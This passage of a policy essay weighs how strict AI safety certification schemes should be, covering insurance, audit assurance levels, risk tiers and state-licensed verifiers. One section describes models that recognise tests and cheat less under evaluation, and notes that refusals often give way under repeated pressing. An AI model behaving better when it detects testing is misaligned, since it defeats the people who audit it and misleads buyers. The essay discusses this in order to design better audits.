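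Insurers could also reward certified companies by charging them less. Trout and colleagues report that nuclear insurers vary their prices by up to about 40% based on engineers' safety reports, and that cyber insurers give discounts of up to 25% for good security. They want AI insurers to do the same. The lead author and two co-authors work for AIUC, the insurer behind AIUC-1, so they have a commercial interest in the idea.

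For now, insurers are mostly backing away from covering AI. Ordinary policies often cover it without mentioning it, so careful and careless companies may pay the same. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy forms in the United States, introduced a form that excludes generative AI from general liability cover. Fenwick, a law firm, says exclusions are more common than explicit cover. Some specialist policies exist, such as one Cowbell announced in November for American businesses whose AI agents act on their behalf (Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs*, 2026). But the largest limits Trout and colleagues found were $50 million, and they advise insurers to exclude losses caused by defects in the underlying model. A developer that made its model safer would therefore gain little from cheaper insurance for its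 customers.

No study seems to have measured how much a safety label adds to an AI company's actual sales, or found an insurer that charges less because of one. Without such evidence, a scheme owner should assume the premium is small, which favours a lenient bar. In the wide-cost industry, halving the premium buyers pay lowered the best bar from 9 to 4.

### A bar that one company meets, or none

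In Fischer and Lyon's model, an industry has so many firms that a slightly higher bar attracts only a slightly smaller share of them. But only a few companies develop the most capable AI. If the best bar would attract 16% of firms, a label would have 160 members in an industry of a thousand, but one or two among the nine developers in the AI Safety Index. A small rise in the bar can then take the label from one member to none, as raising it from a C+ to a B would in that index.

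A label with one member has problems that a small forestry label doesn't. A government can't easily require it in a contract, because that would hand the contract to one company. The scheme owner also depends on that company for fees and for knowledge of what is feasible, so the standard may come to describe whatever the company already does. Rivals can then dismiss the label as advertising, sometimes rightly.

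A label for AI models can have few members and still cover most of the market. Trout and colleagues report that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google hold over 80% of the market for models that businesses pay to build on. If all three met a strict bar, the label would cover more of its market than the FSC does after three decades. This weakens the usual argument that a strict label stays in a niche. But the number of customers is a poor guide to the danger, because a developer with few paying customers could still release a model that helps someone make a weapon.

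Concentration therefore favours a fairly strict bar, but one that at least two or three leading companies can reach. Concentration matters much less for products built on these models, such as customer-service agents, because thousands of companies make them. Setting a bar for those products is much like setting one for coffee or buildings.

### Standards that age in months

The table compares how long the requirements of several schemes stay the same. The figures for the AI standards come from Trout and colleagues.

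| Standard or label | Time between versions |
|---|---|
| AIUC-1 | Three months |
| Energy Star requirement for fridges, 2004 to 2008 | Just over four years |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Probably five years |
| EU energy label for appliances | Ten years or more, by design |

Fridges improve slowly, but the length of the tasks that AI agents can finish on their own doubles roughly every four months, according to Trout and colleagues. At that rate, task length would grow eightfold in the year of notice that Energy Star usually gives, and about 30,000-fold in the five years between versions of ISO/IEC 42001. The trend may not last that long, but even one doubling a year would mean 32-fold growth over those five years.

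A standard can last five years in such a field only if it stays general. Trout and colleagues show this with hallucinations, the false statements that AI systems present as fact. ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't mention them and requires a company only to define and document how it checks its systems. AIUC-1 prescribes particular safeguards, such as filters that compare an answer with its sources. AIUC's staff wrote this comparison, but they acknowledge that their own standard is more burdensome and "something of a moving target". A firm that redesigns its product for the January version may have to do so again in April, with only a few months to recover the cost of each redesign, which will be hardest for small firms.

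Rapid progress in AI also makes it hard to start with a low bar and raise it later. Trout and colleagues report that scores on published tests of helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty have kept improving with each generation of leading models. Every new model could soon pass a low bar set on such a test, and the label would get credit for progress that was coming anyway. The scheme owner would have to raise the bar several times a year, with too little notice for firms to prepare. For anything measured by a test score, rapid change therefore favours a bar that is strict from the start. For safeguards that a company has to build and maintain, the burden of constant revision favours a less strict starting bar.

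### Test scores that flatter the model

A web designer can measure the contrast between text and background and know whether the page passes, but nobody can measure a model's safety this way, partly because a model may be able to tell that it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports eight experiments on how 37 open models recognise tests and whether this changes their behaviour. It warns that when models treat tests and real use differently, safety scores become "optimistic upper bounds". A buyer would then see a better score than the product deserves.

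Suppose a model cheats on 10% of ordinary tasks but only 2% of tasks that it recognises as tests. If it recognises three tests in four, it scores 4% and earns a label that allows cheating on up to 5% of test tasks. The scheme owner could lower the limit to 3%, but a model that recognised nine tests in ten would score 2.8% and pass, though it would be just as unreliable in use. A stricter bar here partly rewards models for recognising tests. Most fridges can't recognise a test, although the same problem would arise with any machine that ran differently in the laboratory.

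Longer tests help find some weaknesses. Trout and colleagues note that a model which refuses a harmful request on the first attempt often complies by the tenth, so testers should keep pressing it throughout a conversation. They consider standard benchmarks good for comparing models but less useful for judging a particular product. Better tests require skilled people, who are already scarce.

A scheme owner can avoid scores by checking whether a company has certain safeguards. Trout and colleagues compare this to asking whether a car has brakes instead of how quickly it stops. An auditor can confidently say whether a safeguard exists, but most established companies will pass, so the label is usually lenient.

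A scheme owner couldn't learn from even a perfect test score how much risk a higher bar removes. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* points out that nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the chance of catastrophe, so the cuts of 90% and 40% in the accident example had to be invented.

Engineers often add a safety margin when measurements are poor. A scheme owner could do the same by allowing a 2% failure rate in the test when buyers can accept at most 5% in use. This works if the test understates the problem by about the same amount for every model. It fails if some models are much better than others at recognising tests, because they will pass whatever the margin. Weak checks also do more damage to a strict label than to a lenient one. Until tests improve, the measurement problem therefore favours a lenient bar based on requirements that auditors can verify, and scheme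 owners have a reason to fund better tests before they tighten the scores they require.

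## How an AI safety certificate could be tiered

Until tests of AI models improve, buyers can learn more from a certificate about how hard outsiders looked for problems than about how safe the model is. *Frontier AI Auditing*, the most detailed proposal for tiering AI certificates, sorts them by depth of checking into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). Miles Brundage, a former policy chief at OpenAI, published it with more than 40 co-authors in January 2026.

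| Level | Time | What auditors can see | What they do | Rough cost | Earliest feasible date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, with safety filters on or off; a few internal documents | Test for dangerous abilities, attempt some attacks, interview key staff | $300,000–600,000 | Now |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Part of the inner workings of key systems; samples of training logs; safety documents | Repeat some of the company's own tests, attack the systems at length, interview staff across departments | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
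| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, training data and decisions, with authority to examine anything | Monitor continuously, review big decisions as the company makes them | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Also tamper-evident records from the computing hardware | Send in several independent teams, inspect sites unannounced, pay whistleblowers | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

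An AAL-1 auditor might report that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. The auditor takes the company's word for most other things, and so would miss abilities that take skill to draw out and anything the company hid.

An AAL-2 auditor can say that it repeated the company's tests, got the same results and confirmed that the company followed its own rules for releasing the model. The audit would catch sloppy work, or a company that published only its best scores. But the auditor checks only samples and assumes the company isn't deceiving it, so it could miss a training run the company didn't disclose.

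At AAL-3, auditors account for the company's computing power, which lets them confirm that no hidden training run exceeded an agreed size. They still have to trust the monitoring equipment. AAL-4 is for audits where they expect a well-funded attempt to cheat, such as those checking an agreement between the United States and China.

*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for every frontier developer, meaning one whose general-purpose systems are at most a year behind the best. It recommends AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leaders, for example companies that released a system within three months of the state of the art during the past year. Cost shouldn't stop them, since a $1 million audit would be about 0.03% of annual spending for a developer that spends $10 billion on AI over three years. Skilled auditors and secure ways to share confidential information with them are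 harder to find than the money.

The two top levels aren't feasible yet because they depend on tools and institutions that are missing or untested. Auditors would need reliable ways to track a company's computing power and to detect tampering with its records. One system that lets outsiders test a model without either side seeing the other's secrets has worked in trials with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, but only on small models. AAL-3 also requires someone other than the developer to pay the auditors, and an oversight body to read their full reports.

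### A high level does not mean a safe model

An assurance level grades how thoroughly an auditor checked a developer, not how safe the developer is. If developer A has an AAL-1 report that found nothing alarming and developer B has an AAL-3 report that found serious weaknesses, a badge that showed only the level would make B look safer. The badge therefore needs to show the finding as well as the level. Most published reports will probably be favourable, as most certificates are now, because developers can fix problems before the auditor publishes.

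Brundage and co-authors want auditors to assess whole companies, because an accurate finding about one product can mislead buyers about the rest. A developer may show auditors its well-behaved public chatbot while its staff use a more capable internal model with fewer restrictions. Or it may protect its public service well but store the model carelessly, so that a thief could run a copy without any safeguards. Thieves have already stolen research secrets from at least two frontier companies.

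Findings can go out of date quickly, so under the proposal each would lapse automatically when the facts behind it changed. Auditors would review slow-changing areas such as management once or twice a year, look again after each major release or incident, and use software to monitor the model's everyday behaviour. A hospital could then check whether a certificate from March still applied to the version it was using in June.

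Some of the people behind the proposal would gain from it. Several co-authors work for organisations that test or insure AI systems. Fortune (2026) reported that Brundage's nonprofit institute has taken money from the AI Underwriting Company, which owns the AIUC-1 standard, and from Fathom, which campaigns for state-approved AI verifiers. These interests are a reason to be careful with the claim that the market needs more auditing, but they don't make the levels less useful as a vocabulary.

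### Sorting products by danger

Somebody also has to decide how much checking a product needs, based on how much harm it could do. In *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), a developer estimates how likely and how severe a system's possible harms are, places the system in a tier, and applies the safeguards it has already promised for that tier. A 1% chance of serious harm might be acceptable and a 5% chance unacceptable, while for minor harm the two figures might be 85% and 95%. Safeguards can move a system down a tier, but if they can't make the risk acceptable, the developer shouldn't release the system.

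Many leading developers have safety policies with such tiers, but most rely on tests of what a model can do. A test may show that a model can explain how to make a pathogen, but the risk also depends on who would try to make one and what would stop them. Each company also sets its own thresholds, so one company's "high" may be another's "medium". Caputo and colleagues point out that the public has had little say in how much risk is acceptable.

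The EU's AI Act sets different rules for different uses of AI. It bans a few, such as social scoring, and places heavy duties on "high-risk" ones, such as software that screens job applicants. Chatbot providers must inform people that they are talking to a machine, and the Act places no special duties on most other software. General-purpose models fall under the separate rules behind the Code of Practice.

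Danger is hard to measure, so legislators often use size as a stand-in. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Its lower tier is for developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. Its upper tier starts at $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. A developer that trained a dangerous model cheaply would fall outside both tiers. Officials could raise these thresholds but not lower them.

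The grid below combines how dangerous a system is with how thoroughly it is checked. The AALs were designed for frontier companies, so applying them to a customer-service agent is only illustrative.

| | Vendor's own word | Outside tests for a few weeks (AAL-1) | Outside examination for months (AAL-2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Lower danger:** a customer-service agent that answers questions and issues small refunds | Enough if it only answers questions | Worth a cheaper version if it can move money or see customers' accounts | Costs more than the likely harm |
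| **Higher danger:** a frontier model that could help with cyberattacks | Not enough, because the harm falls on people who never chose the product | The minimum for any frontier developer | The goal for the leading developers |

Suppose an attacker could trick the refund agent out of $50,000 before anyone noticed. A $300,000 audit would cost six times the loss it might prevent, so the vendor should buy a short test for a few thousand dollars instead. For the frontier model, a $1 million audit is worth the money even if it has only a small chance of preventing a major attack.

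The grid still leaves out the bar. A useful certificate for the refund agent might state that the agent is in the lower danger tier, that attackers succeeded in fewer than 2% of attempts, and that an outside firm tested it for four days in November. A buyer could compare each of these facts with those on a rival's certificate. A single gold badge would merge them, so nobody could tell whether it meant a safe product, a careful test or a harmless use.

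### State-approved verifiers

Several American states and some members of Congress want governments to license the organisations that check AI companies, usually called independent verification organisations (IVOs). The table shows the status of the main measures in late 2026.

| Measure | Status | Who must undergo checks |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois, Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | Signed on 6 July | Frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, once a year |
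| California, SB 813 | Signed on 9 September | Nobody |
| Connecticut, pilot programme | Enacted | Nobody; the state may approve up to five verifiers |
| Virginia, study of licensing | Under way; a bill could follow in early 2027 | Nobody |
| Congress, FRONTIER Act | In committee | Developers in the bill's two size tiers |

Illinois is the exception, and in July DLA Piper (2026) called its AI law the only one in the United States that requires third-party audits. Most of the law applies from January 2027, according to Wilson Sonsini (2026). Auditors will check whether developers have complied with the law, which mainly requires them to publish, update and follow a safety framework, so a developer with an undemanding framework could pass.

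California came close to adopting two levels. In the version of the bill SB 813 analysed in July, a state commission would have written a minimum standard for complying with state law and an advanced standard for AI that went well beyond it (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 813*, 2026). Ordinary auditors would have checked the minimum, but only designated verifiers would have been qualified to check the advanced standard. Amendments on 24 August removed the commission and both standards. The Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade group whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, welcomed the cuts but still opposed the bill. The legislature passed it six days after the amendments.

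The signed law, as printed in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until January 2028 to decide how verifiers can qualify. Applicants will propose their own benchmarks and methods. Companies may pay their verifier, but the fee can't depend on the result. In a lawsuit over harm caused by AI, a court must treat an audit as relevant but not conclusive. A companion law creates a register of AI auditors and bars anyone who isn't on it from selling audits, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*.

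### Whether verifiers would compete by being lenient

AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues that verifiers would be lenient, because under most of these plans the developer picks and pays its verifier. California's ban on fees that depend on the result doesn't prevent this, because a developer can still replace a strict verifier the next year, as plants in Gujarat could under the old rules. California's verifiers could also compete on the standard itself, since each will propose its own methods and the state no longer has to write a minimum.

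Even a respected tester may need the developer's money. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated how OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the investigation ran on OpenAI credits and used $400,000 worth of computing. This doesn't mean that METR went easy on OpenAI, but a tester without credits couldn't have done the work.

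Under the FRONTIER Act, a verifier would lose its licence if a model it approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had already reported the weakness and recommended an adequate fix that the developer ignored. This threat works only if somebody discovers the failure. Suppose a lenient verifier has three clients, each with a 1% chance a year of a failure that becomes public. It could expect to keep its licence for about 30 years. Routine rechecks by the government would be a stronger deterrent. The exception also gives verifiers a reason to report every small weakness, and a long list could make the serious ones easy to miss.

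*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* instead proposes requiring developers to carry liability insurance, so that insurers who misjudged a developer would lose their own money. That could work for ordinary accidents. But the FRONTIER Act counts damage as catastrophic from $1 billion, and the largest AI policy limits that Trout and colleagues found were $50 million. An insurer with so little at stake would have only a weak reason to look for catastrophic risks.

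Other proposals change who pays the evaluator or who chooses it. Anthropic has suggested pooled funding and safeguards against shopping for a lenient evaluator, according to Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*. Fathom, the sponsor of SB 813, thinks competition between verifiers suits voluntary certificates better than compulsory ones. Gujarat's results support a more drastic step, assigning auditors at random and paying them from a common fund. None of the state laws requires this.

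### Four designs compared

A scheme owner could set one strict bar, set one basic bar, offer several levels, or put a demanding voluntary level on top of a legal minimum. The table gives the likely results of each option for AI developers, based on how other labels have worked.

| Design | Who would join | What firms near the line would do | How a rival could undercut it | How the bar would rise |
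|---|---|---|---|---|
| One strict bar | Two or three leaders | Improve if the gap is small; otherwise ignore the label | Offer an easier label | The owner can raise it at will, but may lose every member |
| One basic bar | Nearly everyone | Fix a few gaps and stop | Little room below it | By dates announced in advance |
| Several levels | Most firms, many at the bottom | Do just enough for the next level | Copy the levels and make each easier | By adding a top level or regrading everyone |
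| Legal minimum and one demanding voluntary level | Everyone the law covers; leaders at the upper level if it pays | Meet the minimum; a few go further | Offer a label between the two | Legislators raise the minimum, usually slowly |

A single strict bar is more likely to work in AI than in forestry, because three companies supply most of the models that businesses build on. But other developers can already get certified under ISO/IEC 42001, which is easier, and many buyers won't know the difference. A strict label also does nothing about a careless developer that never applies.

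A single basic bar would reach more developers but change each one less. The best argument for it is that certifiers can raise it with notice, as Energy Star did for fridges. An AI scheme could do the same for safeguards, for example by announcing that from next January every certified agent must ask a person before deleting files. This would not work for minimum test scores, because scores improve too fast.

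Several levels give the leaders a reason to exceed the minimum, but past experience suggests that firms will cluster at the thresholds, as LEED buildings did at exactly 39 points. Each level also needs enough members to be useful. With nine leading developers and four levels, the average level would hold about two companies, and each would know that its own choice determined what counted as normal. Levels make more sense for the thousands of firms that build products on these models. Even there, the levels should rank only how well products perform, and the label should state separately how thoroughly they were checked.

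A legal minimum with a voluntary level above it resembles organic farming in Germany, where two-thirds of the organic land meets a stricter private standard. Under Fischer and Lyon's formulas, in an industry where costs vary widely, a strict label at 9 units brings a total improvement of 1.40, with or without a lenient rival at 1.53. If the law required every firm to do 1.53 units, 8.4% of firms would still choose the strict label and the rest would have to meet the minimum, for a total of 2.16. The gain comes from firms that would otherwise have had no label. About half of the industry would spend more on complying than it recovered from buyers, which helps to explain why firms lobby against a minimum.

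The design also does best in the earlier example of five developers that might each cause an accident. Suppose the law cut every developer's risk by 40% and the voluntary level cut the two leaders' risk by 90%. If the leaders were the safer companies, the chance of at least one accident would be 8.9%, compared with 14.4% for the strict label alone and 9.8% for the lenient one. If the leaders were the more dangerous companies, it would be 2.8%, compared with 3.9% and 7.6%. These figures assume that everyone obeys the law, but compliance can fall far short, as it has with web accessibility.

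American law so far sets only part of a minimum standard. California, New York and Illinois have passed frontier AI laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). None of those duties limits how often a model may fail. Fathom proposes compulsory checks for catastrophic risks, such as biological weapons and loss of control, and voluntary checks for ordinary harm to people and property. That division fits the evidence on what buyers will pay for.

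### Does a voluntary certificate delay the law?

A certificate can delay binding law, because a firm that profits from a label will spend more to stop a law that would make the label pointless. Legislators may also think the label has solved the problem. A label can also weaken existing law. An early version of SB 813 would have shielded certified developers from some lawsuits, so a lenient certificate would have left victims worse off than no certificate. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than people.

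On the other hand, a certificate can make later legislation easier by training auditors and showing which requirements are practical. California's experience suggests that the lack of auditors has held back legislation. At least four of its AI bills lost a requirement for outside audits before their final vote. Business groups opposing the bill to register auditors said that AI auditing was "virtually non-existent" and lacked professional standards. In 2026 the Business Software Alliance called it premature to approve verifiers before the legislature had decided which uses of AI needed them. Together, these objections would block both audit requirements and the approval of auditors, because each makes one wait for the other. A voluntary scheme can start without settling which comes first.

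Companies that already meet a standard may also come to support a law, since it would impose the same costs on their competitors. OpenAI and Anthropic both backed the Illinois audit requirement. In 2024 Anthropic expected outside testing to become a legal requirement eventually but wanted industry and government to try it first. In June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for compulsory tests and for the power to block unsafe models. He said this was because the dangers had arrived, so the change isn't evidence that voluntary testing led Anthropic to support the law.

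The companies still disagree about what should follow a failed test. Fathom reports that Anthropic would let the government stop a release, while OpenAI would give it only an advisory role. The House draft that came before the FRONTIER Act would have had attorneys general go to court. According to BillTrack50, the FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

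Federal law could also remove a minimum that states have already set. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the earlier bipartisan draft would have overridden state AI laws for three years. BillTrack50 says the FRONTIER Act would override state rules that impose new duties on transparency, auditing and incident reporting. If Congress passed it, the federal audit requirement would probably replace the one in Illinois. The federal requirement would be stronger for the largest developers because licensed verifiers would assess whether their safeguards were adequate.

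The White House accord is the nearest thing to a test of whether voluntary promises delay the law. The companies signed it in late September, while the FRONTIER Act was waiting in committee. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that no AI bill had reached the House floor by mid-September, so the accord can't explain the wait before then. The promises will have delayed the law if members of Congress start citing the accord as a reason to drop compulsory audits, but they will have prepared it if members copy the accord's commitments into the bill and add penalties.
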